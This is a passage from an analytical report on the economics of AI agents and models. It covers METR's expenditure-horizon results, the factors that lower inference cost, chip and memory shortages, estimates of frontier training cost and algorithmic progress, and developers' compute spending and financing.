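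Stakenborg revised the model after Ord commented that the chance of success probably falls more slowly on long tasks. Repeated attempts would then be cheaper, and Ord suggested that the cost of human verification might become the main obstacle. The model's cost estimates are also sensitive to AI progress. With a horizon of 16 hours instead of five, a 16-hour task would take two attempts on average and cost about $800, a third of the human price. Breaking long projects into parts that a person can check separately would also help, though Stakenborg points out that the handoffs cost money and some work doesn't divide cleanly.

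### Agents with $10,000 to spend

METR (2026) published newer cost data in July from an experiment on open-ended improvement. The experiment used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated that a further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500, based on interviews and an AI model's analysis of the code.

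METR then gave each of six AI models up to $10,000 and compared their progress with what people would have achieved for the same money. Agents tend to gain quickly at first and then slow down, while the returns to human work in this contest had stayed steady. METR calls the budget at which people catch up the expenditure horizon. It was $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8, which found an improvement of about 1.5%, and $2,300 for GPT-5.5, which found about 1%. For $10,000, people would have gained about 4%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from the previous summer, found no improvement that held up in a careful retest, so their horizons were zero.

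These results support Ord on one point, since spending more on an agent quickly stopped paying off. But token prices had little to do with that. Experiments on rented chips made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, partly because METR's setup was inefficient. The trend also goes against Ord, because it was worth spending thousands of dollars on runs with the newer models but nothing on runs with the older ones.

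The figures depend on the estimate of human productivity. If people need only $1,000 for a 1% gain, the expenditure horizon of Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if they need $10,000, it rises to $14,400. The figures also include agents' work that people might reject. The contest's maintainer judged that only about 60% of the speedup from Opus 4.8 and 50% of that from GPT-5.5 came from changes worth accepting.

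The newest model in the experiment is several releases behind the best models of December 2026. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the experiment left out Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and that Anthropic says Opus 5 reaches similar performance with 26% fewer steps on average. Fewer steps would probably lower an agent's costs, but how much they would extend its expenditure horizon depends on whether the agent also finds better ideas.

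### The measurements that would settle it

Resolving the dispute requires plotting results against spending for people and for each new model on the same tasks, an approach METR's review describes in general terms. METR or another evaluator would have to run old and new models in the same scaffold, tell them their budget in advance, and record the actual bill for every run, including cached tokens, failed attempts and experiments. The tasks would have to include projects that take several weeks. The human comparison should use people who already know the work, and should record how long they take both to do the job themselves and to check an agent's output.

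Ord's claim would have strong support if the cost ratio at each new model's horizon rose from release to release under those conditions, or if horizons grew much more slowly under a fixed cap. A flat ratio that included failures would be strong evidence against the claim. Rerunning the same tasks a year later with the cheapest model able to do them would test Epoch AI's objection by showing how quickly tasks that were once too expensive became worth giving to an agent.

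## What makes models cheaper to run, and whether it can continue

Whether a job that is too expensive for an agent today becomes affordable next year depends on three quantities:

cost of a task = tokens per task × computation per token × price of computation

The cost of running a model on a task is the number of tokens it uses, times the computation per token, times the price of that computation. Because these factors multiply, modest improvements in each produce a large one overall. If a model uses half as many tokens, does half as much computation for each, and runs on chips that do the same work for two thirds of the price, the task costs a sixth of what it did. Developers can often lower one factor by raising another. Customers also pay the developer's margin, which is not included in this calculation.

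### Fewer tokens

On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2 matched o4-mini's score with 5 million tokens instead of 43 million, but each token cost nearly three times as much. OpenAI doesn't publish enough to tell whether the higher price reflects a larger model that does more computation for each token or a higher profit margin.

Larger models could also explain the shorter answers. Epoch AI notes that models are getting exponentially better at reasoning within a single forward pass, the run through the network that produces one token. A model that can do more reasoning in each pass needs fewer tokens, but it may also need more parameters. That would raise the cost per token and offset some of the savings from using fewer tokens.

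The software around a model can also save tokens. OpenAI's agent software now loads a tool's description only when the agent needs it and, by default, cuts off the tool's output at 10,000 tokens, according to Latent Space's *GPT 5.6 price cut by 20%-80%*. An agent rereads its history at every step, so if a tool returns 100,000 tokens and the agent takes another 40 steps, the cap saves it from rereading 3.6 million tokens, though these would have been billed at the low price for cached text.

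No model can keep shortening its work forever. At Luna's reduced price, the budget for a GPQA question already covered only about 330 output tokens, and another eightfold cut would leave room for a sentence or two. Longer jobs have a higher minimum, because an agent has to read the files it changes and check the results. Epoch AI points out that harder tasks often need more steps, and that reinforcement learning doesn't seem to fit more of those steps into each forward pass. Large savings are most likely on tasks that models have only just learned and still do inefficiently.

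### Getting the same quality from fewer parameters

Each parameter a model uses takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. A model that uses 100 billion parameters therefore needs about 200 billion FLOP per token, plus extra work that grows with the length of the text. The chip must also fetch the parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. In a LessWrong post, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues divide techniques for cheaper inference into those that need fewer parameters for the same quality and those that make each parameter cheaper to run.

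Distillation, which trains a smaller model on a stronger one's outputs, belongs to the first group. The smaller model learns from reasoning it might never have found by trial and error.

Developers also make models cheaper to run by training smaller ones on more text. The Chinchilla scaling laws describe the balance between model size and quantity of text that produces the best model for a given amount of training computation. A model smaller than this costs more to train to the same quality, but saves money on every token afterwards. If the extra training costs $50 million and the smaller model saves $1 per million tokens, the developer recovers the cost after 50 trillion tokens.

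Sparse models, also called mixture-of-experts models, use only some of their parameters for each token. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion parameters but uses about 32 billion per token, which cuts the arithmetic about 31-fold. The other parameters still have to stay in memory because the next token may use them.

Gundlach and colleagues found that sparse models offered much of the best value among open-weight models at middling and high scores on GPQA Diamond. Dense models, which use every parameter for every token, were the cheapest way to get low scores. Dividing a small model into experts may leave each one too small to be useful. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of sparsity, because the sparse models were often newer and had other improvements.

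### Making each parameter cheaper to run

Lower precision means storing and multiplying numbers with fewer bits. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives the rule of thumb that halving the bits doubles a chip's speed. The usual formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

Batching means serving many customers at once. A chip can use each set of model parameters it fetches on hundreds of requests before fetching the next set, so moving the data costs less per request.

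Caching stores the intermediate results for text the model has already processed. Without it, the model would have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new token. Keeping the cache between requests makes cached text cheap for agents.

In speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts the next few tokens and the main model checks all the predictions in one pass. Each correct prediction saves a pass through the main model. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), the best versions generate text three times as fast, but they don't speed up processing the prompt, so total output rises by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

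Epoch AI calculated how Kimi K2.6 would run on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips if the hardware performed as specified. Each request contains 8,000 tokens and gets a 1,000-token reply. The figures in the table come from Epoch's formulas. They exclude any gain from speculative decoding and assume each chip rents for $4 an hour.

| Customers served at once | Output tokens per second, whole rack | Output tokens per second, each customer | Cost per million output tokens |
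|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 109,000 | 1,088 | $0.74 |
| 400 | 374,000 | 935 | $0.21 |
| 870 | 667,000 | 766 | $0.12 |
| 1,740 | 667,000 | 383 | $0.12 |

Increasing the number of customers from 100 to 870 cuts the cost sixfold. Beyond that, arithmetic is the bottleneck, and adding customers only makes each of them wait longer. Real racks produce fewer tokens than this calculation predicts. In a version that included speculative decoding, Epoch AI's estimate for a rack fell from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000 when it adjusted the calculation to fit 111 actual runs.

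Long documents and agent histories reduce the benefit of batching because each customer's cached text is separate and the chip has to fetch all of it. With 25,000 tokens of input instead of 8,000, the largest useful batch falls from about 870 customers to 130. Running the same model, the Blackwell chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion tokens a second for requests of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million, a fortieth as many, for requests of 128,000. As agents take on longer jobs, the cost of each token could rise even if all these techniques improve.

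### How small a capable model can be

Ruiloba Portilla compared the size of published models with the size that would have been optimal for their training computation. Each year the ratio fell to about 0.58 times its previous value, halving every 15 months. For sparse models, the comparison includes only the parameters used for each token, so the trend reflects both greater sparsity and training on more text.

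Models can still grow while the ratio of their actual size to their optimal size falls, because the optimal size grows roughly with the square root of training computation. If a developer used four times as much training computation every year, the optimal size would double each year, and a model with 0.58 times its predecessor's ratio would still be 16% larger. The falling ratio slows the growth in running costs at the frontier and lowers running costs for models that only need to match an older one.

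De Vries, as cited by Ruiloba Portilla, estimated the minimum size at about 30% of the training-optimal size. A series of models that started at the optimum and followed the 0.58 trend would shrink to that size in a little over two years. But Sardana and colleagues trained models on as many as 10,000 tokens per parameter and found no such limit in their loss (the average error in predicting text).

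Work by Huang and colleagues may help explain the difference. They found that below a certain size, models can't learn rare and complex tasks even with unlimited data, because common tasks use up their capacity. Loss is an average over all text, most of it ordinary, so it could keep improving while a model misses rare cases. That would also fit Epoch AI's observation that heavily distilled models are brittle.

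Inkling-Small, a recent open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines, shows a similar pattern. It is about a quarter the size of the original Inkling. Latent Space reports that it came within a point of the original on Artificial Analysis's general index, but was weaker on factual knowledge and some agent tasks. If this is typical, routine work can keep moving to smaller models long after unfamiliar work has stopped doing so.

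### Savings that run out

Some of the techniques can't be repeated indefinitely. Going from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers halves their size three times and makes models about eight times faster, but only two more halvings are possible before each parameter is a single bit. Epoch AI thinks developers had taken most of the easy gains by 2025. Further compression can also reduce accuracy. The software company Unsloth compressed Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model, from 1.56 terabytes to 594 gigabytes, and the smallest version reportedly kept only 78.9% of the accuracy.

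The table shows the limit on gains from batching. The gains from speculative decoding overlap with these because both methods reduce the time a chip spends waiting for data. Once a chip spends all its time on arithmetic, neither can help further. A company that adopts all these methods gets a large one-time saving and then needs new ones to cut costs further.

The LessWrong post gave two reasons to think more savings were available in 2025. First, the cost per parameter had fallen relatively little among the best models, which suggested that standard techniques could still improve them. Second, some alternative designs were untried. Most language models write one token at a time, and each token takes slightly more work than the one before. Diffusion models can produce many tokens in parallel, and recurrent networks take the same time for every token, however long the text. Nobody has yet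 shown that either can replace the usual design at the frontier.

### Separating algorithms, chips and competition

Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models to separate technical progress from shrinking profit margins, because competition between hosts should keep these models' prices close to their running costs.

They measured how quickly the price of a given score fell among all the best-value models, and then among open-weight models alone. They attributed the extra fall in the full group to competition. They then divided the open-weight trend by an estimate of the fall in chip costs, and treated what remained as algorithmic progress.

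| Test | Total yearly fall in price | Due to competition | Due to chips | Due to algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 1.2-fold | 1.4-fold | 3.2-fold |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7-fold | 2.5-fold | 1.4-fold | 3.3-fold |

The total is the product of the last three columns, apart from rounding. Algorithmic progress came out at about threefold a year on both tests, which is also a common estimate for training. In this study the term covers shorter reasoning, better training data, distillation, sparsity and more efficient software, so it includes reductions in both tokens per task and computation per token.

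On a logarithmic scale, competition accounted for more than a third of the fall in price on the mathematics problems, but less than a tenth on the science questions. Developers can't cut their margins forever, and if margins had stayed constant, the price of a given mathematics score would have fallen 4.7-fold a year instead of 11.7-fold.

The threefold figure is uncertain. The 90% intervals run from 1.5 to 6.8 on GPQA Diamond and from 1.4 to 7.9 on the mathematics test. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, not just the best-value ones, the estimate fell to 1.9 on the mathematics test, and the price of a given score on GPQA Diamond rose slightly after the adjustment for chips. The method also assumes that hosts' margins didn't change. If hosts of open-weight models were still cutting their margins during the study, some of the apparent technical progress came from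 competition.

In the earlier LessWrong post, the same team estimated that the price of a token at a given quality was falling 3- to 10-fold a year, after trying to remove the effects of competition and chips. Input token prices were falling almost twice as fast as output token prices, so the savings were smaller for models that generate long chains of reasoning than for models that mostly process input.

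### What a dollar buys in chips

The performance per dollar of the AI chips that companies buy has risen about 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Epoch AI calculated this by dividing the total performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them. At that rate, the price of a given amount of computation falls by a third each year, and a tenfold fall takes nearly six years. Chips therefore contribute much less than algorithms to the falling cost of a task. Replacing the older figure in Gundlach and colleagues' calculation with 49% lowers their estimate of algorithmic progress on GPQA Diamond only slightly, from 3.2 to 3.1.

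Chip performance per dollar improves in bursts. It grew only 6% a year from the start of 2023 to the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A delay to the next generation of chips could bring another year of slow growth without changing the long-run trend.

Performance here means the chip's theoretical maximum speed, adjusted for precision so that moving to 4-bit numbers doesn't count as progress. But memory often limits how quickly a model can generate text. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. New chips are therefore improving faster at running agents than their arithmetic speed implies.

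Chip prices also include a profit margin. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU v6e does about 2.5 times as much computation per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, partly because Google gets its chips at close to the cost of making them, while Nvidia's customers also pay for Nvidia's profit. Stronger competition between chip designers could therefore make computation cheaper without any technical advance. As with competition between model developers, this would be a one-time saving.

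### Shortages of memory and advanced chips

High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor, is now the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI found that its share of spending on components rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in quantity. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), all three had effectively sold out as of May 2026, and some customers had offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines. Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027.

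The memory shortage affects some techniques for cheaper inference more than others. Sparse models do less arithmetic but still need memory for all their parameters, and agents with long histories need memory for their caches, so the shortage affects both more heavily. Lower precision, smaller models and cache compression all reduce the need for memory. Kimi K2.6 compresses its cache, which requires three to four times as much arithmetic in part of the calculation but moves far less data.

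Packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory, limited AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025. The shortage eased after the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC expanded its capacity. Processor manufacturing could be the next constraint. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory by value in 2025, but only about 12% of its most advanced processor manufacturing. Until now they could get more processor capacity by outbidding phone makers. Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, will need a newer manufacturing process, and AI will take a larger share of that process's capacity. TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that customers were still asking for more.

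### Electricity and borrowing

For AI data centers, getting enough electricity is harder than paying for it. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. If the owner spreads the up-front cost over five years, the total is $8.5 billion a year. Doubling every operating expense, including electricity, would raise that total by only 11%.

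Waiting for a grid connection costs about as much. If chips with a useful life of five years sit idle for the first six months, the owner has to recover the $38 billion in four and a half years, which raises the yearly capital cost by 11%. A longer wait raises the cost further, because newer chips make the idle ones less valuable. Better chips won't remove the need for power, because their energy efficiency improves by roughly 30–40% a year, about as fast as their performance per dollar. Each dollar spent on chips therefore still buys hardware that draws about as much power as before.

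Higher interest rates would also raise costs moderately. If the owner borrows the whole $38 billion and repays it in equal instalments over five years, the data center costs about $9.7 billion a year at 5% interest and about $10.9 billion at 10%, including operations. This 13% increase would happen once, whereas better algorithms have been cutting the cost of a task by about two thirds every year.

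Borrowing could matter more by limiting how much companies build. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that by the third quarter five large technology companies would spend more on equipment and buildings than their operations brought in, so they would need to draw on savings or outside money. But in an August study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

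All these limits affect prices mainly through scarcity. In May, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run a given model was growing 3.4-fold a year while demand for tokens was growing about tenfold. The demand figure is weak because it comes from token counts that mix small and large models. If it is roughly right, buyers will bid up the price of computation, as they did when chip rents rose in 2026. Epoch AI expects the largest models to become more expensive and everyday users to switch to smaller ones that are about as good as today's best.

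### What AI-assisted engineering could add

Models have begun to improve the software that runs them. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol, led by people, did the low-level rewrite that helped cut its serving cost by 20%. Sol also designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model used for speculative decoding, and stepped in when training went wrong. This work raised token-generation efficiency by more than 15%.

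If the two savings are independent, together they cut the cost of running the model by a factor of about 1.44. Algorithmic progress that cuts costs threefold a year produces the same saving in four months. The gains are useful but are not yet a break from the trend.

Better low-level code can speed up models only so much. In the real runs that Epoch AI studied, the chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed. Reaching the full rated speeds would make arithmetic-limited work about 1.5 times faster and memory-limited work about 3.3 times faster. The real limit is lower because some of the lost time is spent passing data between chips. There may be more to gain on hardware with less mature software. In a contest that Latent Space describes, one team more than doubled the performance of AMD's MI355X chip.

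AI could have a larger effect by speeding up research into new training methods and model designs. If it doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, a threefold yearly fall in cost would become ninefold. But developers would also sooner reach any fixed limit, such as the smallest size at which a model can handle unfamiliar work. OpenAI expects its gains to accelerate as its models become more autonomous, but two results from one company are too few to test that.

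### When the decline would continue, slow or reverse

The table combines possible rates of progress. It covers the cost of running a model on a fixed task and excludes changes in profit margins. The first row uses the recent estimates, and the other rows are illustrative.

| What happens | Algorithms, per year | Price of computation, per year | Cost of the same task after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
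| Both trends continue | 3.2-fold saving | Falls by a third | About a fifth |
| Chip prices stop falling | 3.2-fold saving | No change | Just under a third |
| Algorithms slow down | 1.5-fold saving | Falls by a third | Just under half |
| AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress | 10-fold saving | Falls by a third | About a fifteenth |
| Algorithms slow down and a shortage doubles chip prices | 1.5-fold saving | Doubles | A third higher |

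A rapid decline in running costs depends mainly on better algorithms. Once developers have exhausted the savings from lower precision and batching, they will have to keep finding ways to fit the same ability into smaller or sparser models. The decline would slow if small models stopped matching larger ones on varied work, even if they still matched them on tests. A year or two of high memory prices would slow it less.

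With algorithms improving threefold a year, the price of computation would have to more than triple every year to make the same task more expensive. That would be unusual, though a war or blockade that stopped chip production in Taiwan might cause it for a time. Even then, the chips already in use would keep working. A shortage would have a larger effect on the cost of running the best models, because large models working on long jobs need the most memory.

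## Why training the best model costs more each year while matching an old one costs less

Better methods and cheaper chips make a model cheaper to train and run. The cost of training the best model still rises because developers use the savings to train something more ambitious. A company that only wants to match an older model can keep the savings. The gap between the cost of training the best model and the cost of matching an older one depends on how fast methods improve and how long the leading developers can keep increasing their spending.

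### From chips to dollars

The simplest way to estimate the cost of training a model is to multiply the number of chips by the hours they run and the hourly rent per chip. In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on 32 Google chips for 168 hours. At $8 per chip-hour, that cost about $43,000, according to figures from the researcher Andrej Karpathy in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post from February 2026.

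Developers of recent models rarely publish the number of chips or hours, so outsiders usually start from an estimate of the FLOP. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert FLOP to dollars with this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (chip's peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. According to Our World in Data, the largest training run in Epoch AI's database is GPT-6 Astra's, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The table shows what that run would cost on rented Nvidia H100 chips at 25% utilisation and $2 an hour.

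| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Work done in one chip-hour | 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.25 × 3,600 | 8.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP |
| Chip-hours needed | 9.4 × 10²⁶ ÷ 8.9 × 10¹⁷ | 1.06 billion |
| Cost | 1.06 billion × $2 | $2.1 billion |

At this rate, 400,000 chips would take 110 days. Denain and Wu allow 15–35% utilisation for pre-training and rents of $1.50–3.00 per chip-hour, which puts the cost between $1.1 billion and $5.3 billion. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, so a run with a lot of it would cost more. But OpenAI probably used newer chips than the H100, and if those did twice as much work per dollar, the central estimate would drop to about $1.1 billion.

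A developer that owns its chips can use them again after a training run. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) therefore counts only electricity and the value the hardware loses during training. It assumes that chips lose about 28% of their value each year as better ones arrive. Suppose a developer buys $1 billion of hardware and starts a 90-day run a year later. The hardware is then worth about $720 million, and it loses another $58 million during the run.

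Cottier and colleagues estimate that training GPT-4 cost $40 million, counting the hardware's lost value rather than its purchase price, which was about $800 million. The lower figure is better for judging whether the model was worth training, and the higher one for judging how much capital a company needs to build its own cluster. A company that rents needs less money up front but pays more for the run. Training cost estimates based on rental prices were, on average, about twice as high as those based on lost value.

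Neither figure includes staff pay. Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full cost of developing GPT-4 and three other models, including experiments. Pay for researchers and engineers, including equity, made up 29–49% of that cost, hardware 47–64%, and energy only 2–6%.

### How the billion-dollar forecast has fared

Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of a frontier training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. If growth continued at that rate from GPT-4's $40 million, the most expensive run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, put the growth higher. He told Fortune (2024) that costs were roughly tripling each year, because compute was growing fourfold while hardware efficiency was improving only 1.3-fold. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected a run costing close to $1 billion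 in 2024.

Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which tracks Epoch AI's estimates in 2023 dollars, reports that the record training cost was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars by July 2026, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. Since GPT-4 cost $40 million, a tenfold increase gives about $400 million, while the forecast implied about $740 million by that date. Costs had therefore doubled each year since GPT-4, at the bottom of Cottier and colleagues' range.

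GPT-6 Astra came out in September, after Poleg's latest observation. Halving the rental estimates above, to allow for a developer that owns its chips or has a private deal, gives about $500 million on newer chips and $1.1 billion on H100s. So the forecast was right to within a factor of about two, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the $1 billion run has happened. Epoch AI has no compute figure for about half of the notable models in its database, including many of the newest leading ones, so the real record may be higher than the published one.

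The most capable model doesn't always have the most expensive final training run. GPT-5's run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI choosing to focus on post-training, which brought better returns at the time, before the company could do it at the same scale as pre-training. OpenAI's total spending on research compute still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

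### What the rest of the research budget buys

The final training run, which produces the released model, uses less than half of research compute. Denain and Wu compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers that published their accounts when they sold shares in January 2026.

| Developer | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
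| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest pays for experiments at various scales, training data written by AI models, basic research, and models that the developer never releases. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas explained that developers experiment so much because a large training run is risky, and they want to know that the method works before they start. Developers now spend part of their research budgets on AI agents too. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month.

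These shares imply that companies use 4 to 10 times as much compute for all their research as for the final runs. In 2024, Cottier and colleagues assumed a multiple of 1.2 to 4 for developing a single model. The two multiples don't measure quite the same thing, because a company's yearly total includes projects unrelated to any released model. But the comparison suggests that estimates based on the final run, including the ones above, leave out most of the cost of staying at the frontier.

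A company that copies the leaders should need fewer experiments, which may explain MiniMax's higher share. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. But MiniMax's share depends on a rough estimate for one family of video models. Without that estimate, the share falls to about 12%, though this understates the true figure. Z.ai is also well behind the frontier, yet its share is close to OpenAI's. Followers seem to pay for a lot of research too, as Epoch AI concluded, so the cost of a single training run understates the cost of catching up.

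### Developers' total spending on compute

Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the growth in OpenAI's compute spending at threefold a year. OpenAI had committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, according to Epoch AI.

These totals cover serving customers as well as research. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, estimates that less than a third of it went to serving customers. For 2025, Epoch AI estimated $2.7 billion for customers and $4.1 billion for research and training, so the customer share was about 40%. If research took two thirds of the first-half bill, and final training runs took a tenth of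 the research spending, as at OpenAI in 2024, Anthropic's final runs would have cost about $600 million in six months. This is a rough guess, but it shows how spending can reach $10 billion in a quarter while individual runs cost hundreds of millions.

Spending can also rise faster than the amount of compute it buys. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that $5.0 billion, about half of the third-quarter total, went on expensive short-term contracts. Part of the recent growth in spending therefore came from a higher price per chip-hour.

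### How fast the compute for a given result shrinks

Epoch AI estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or fell by a factor of 2.8 each year. The estimate covers only pre-training.

Estimates of catch-up are much higher. They measure how much less compute a later developer needs to match a score already reached. For each level on a general capability index, a line is fitted to the least training compute of any model that had reached that level by each date. For models released from 2023 to 2025, the median across levels is a 16-fold fall each year, and a weighted average is nearly 60-fold.

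The estimates differ partly because catch-up includes more kinds of progress. A follower can train on a stronger model's outputs, called distillation, which the leader couldn't do because no stronger model existed. Better data and reinforcement learning also produce gains in test scores that an estimate limited to pre-training misses. Some of the apparent savings only move spending from training to use, since a reasoning model may reach a score with less training but more computation per answer. Newer models may also have seen more of the test questions.

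The choice of models also affects the result. If the first model to reach a score used an unusually large amount of compute for its time, later models will seem to have made enormous progress. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 are reputed to have used that much. Leaving both out lowers the weighted average from 57-fold to 44-fold, while the median stays at 16. The spread across individual capability levels is a bigger concern. Those results range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, and each is often based on only a few record-setting models. Threefold is probably too low an estimate for catch-up, but we can't tell from these data whether the true rate is closer to 10-fold or 60-fold.

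### Savings that appear only at large scale

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that even the eight-month estimate overstates how fast methods improved. Drawing on separate work by Gundlach and colleagues, it attributes much of the measured progress to the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use, and to the adoption of the Chinchilla scaling laws. Both changes save more compute in larger models.

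Suppose transformers were twice as efficient as LSTMs at the scale of 2018 and 20 times as efficient at the scale of 2025. A developer that adopted transformers in 2018 and then only made them bigger would appear to have become another ten times as efficient by 2025, a gain of 39% a year, without any further improvement to its methods. A small developer using the same design at the 2018 scale would get only the twofold saving. Gains that grow with scale give the largest developers a further reason to scale up.

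Apart from these two changes, the post credits improvements to the core learning method with less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. It tests this account on nanochat, a small model that matched GPT-2's score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks in 2026 and cost $73 to train, about 600 times less than GPT-2. The post suggests that this could break down as follows:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
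|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning methods | 5 |
| Software tuned to the hardware | 2.5 |
| Better training text | 8 |
| All four multiplied together | 600 |

The two prices are fairly reliable, but the breakdown is a guess by someone who admits to having no experience training language models. Excluding hardware improvements, the cost fell 100-fold in seven years, or about 1.9-fold a year, which is slower than Epoch AI's estimate. However, this comparison covers only one, very low level of performance, and nanochat was not designed to minimize compute using every technique available in 2026.

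In 2025, Amodei guessed a higher rate, about fourfold a year. According to the post, this may partly double-count hardware improvements. If engineers make a model work on a new chip that handles lower-precision numbers, the company might call the saving algorithmic, while an outsider would credit the chip. Multiplying the algorithmic and hardware rates would then count the same saving twice.

### What it costs to match an older model

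The next table starts with a $400 million final training run and combines each rate with a price of computation that falls by a third each year.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Cost of matching it after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold | $94 million | $22 million |
| 16-fold | $17 million | $700,000 |
| 60-fold | $4 million | $50,000 |

The last figure isn't credible for a broadly capable model. The fastest rates come from short periods and a few record-setting models, and a score on an index doesn't guarantee equal performance on unfamiliar work. The table also covers only the final training run. If that run took the same share of research compute as at MiniMax and Z.ai, a developer with a $22 million run would spend $100–180 million on research compute in total, though some of that would go towards other models.

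Even at the slowest rate of decline, many more companies can afford the final training run after two years. The fastest declines depend partly on leading companies training new models that followers can distil. If the leaders stopped advancing, or kept their best models private, catching up with the frontier would probably become slower and more expensive.

### Why the leaders don't keep the savings

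Amodei has illustrated the effect of efficiency with a coding test. Suppose training a model to score 40% costs $10 million and training one to score 60% costs $100 million. A method that halves the compute lowers these costs to $5 million and $50 million. The developer could now get the old score for half the price, but the extra cost of going from 40% to 60% also falls, from $90 million to $45 million.

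If the better score would bring in an extra $70 million, the step wasn't worth taking before but is now. The developer's spending then rises from $10 million to $50 million because training became more efficient. This is the Jevons effect again, applied to training, and it happens only if customers will pay enough for the improvement. If the better score brought in only an extra $30 million, the developer would keep the 40% model and save $5 million.

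So far the returns have been large enough to justify spending more on training. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion a year at the start of 2026 to $105 billion a year in August. Competition also encourages developers to reinvest their savings, since a developer that didn't could lose its highest-paying customers to rivals with better models.

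### What could stop the growth in spending

Spending can't grow fourfold a year for long. At that rate, Anthropic's bill of nearly $40 billion a year would reach about $640 billion in two years. That is close to the nearly $700 billion that the largest cloud companies together were expected to invest in AI in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). People disagree about when growth will slow and which limit it will hit first.

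Revenue is the most basic limit on spending, because lenders and shareholders are paying for future sales. Nolan reports that Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third. Even at 47% a quarter, revenue would grow 4.7-fold in a year, enough to keep up with fourfold growth in compute spending. At 30% a quarter, revenue would grow only 2.9-fold, and compute would take a rising share of it. The two companies' combined revenue more than quadrupled in 2025 and grew even faster in 2026, from a higher base, which You and Bye cite as evidence against an imminent slowdown.

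We can't tell from Anthropic's commitments how fast its spending will grow. They total about $895 billion, but Rijo describes them as running over the next two decades. Spread evenly, they would come to about $45 billion a year, only slightly more than the company spends now. Anthropic also expects long-term capacity to replace some of its expensive short-term contracts, so its spending could grow more slowly while its compute use keeps growing quickly.

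Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a project that Anthropic announced when its revenue was under $9 billion a year. In the largest deal, investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the investors can recover money from the chips, and the chip supplier Broadcom covers most of the remaining loss on $30 billion of the loans.

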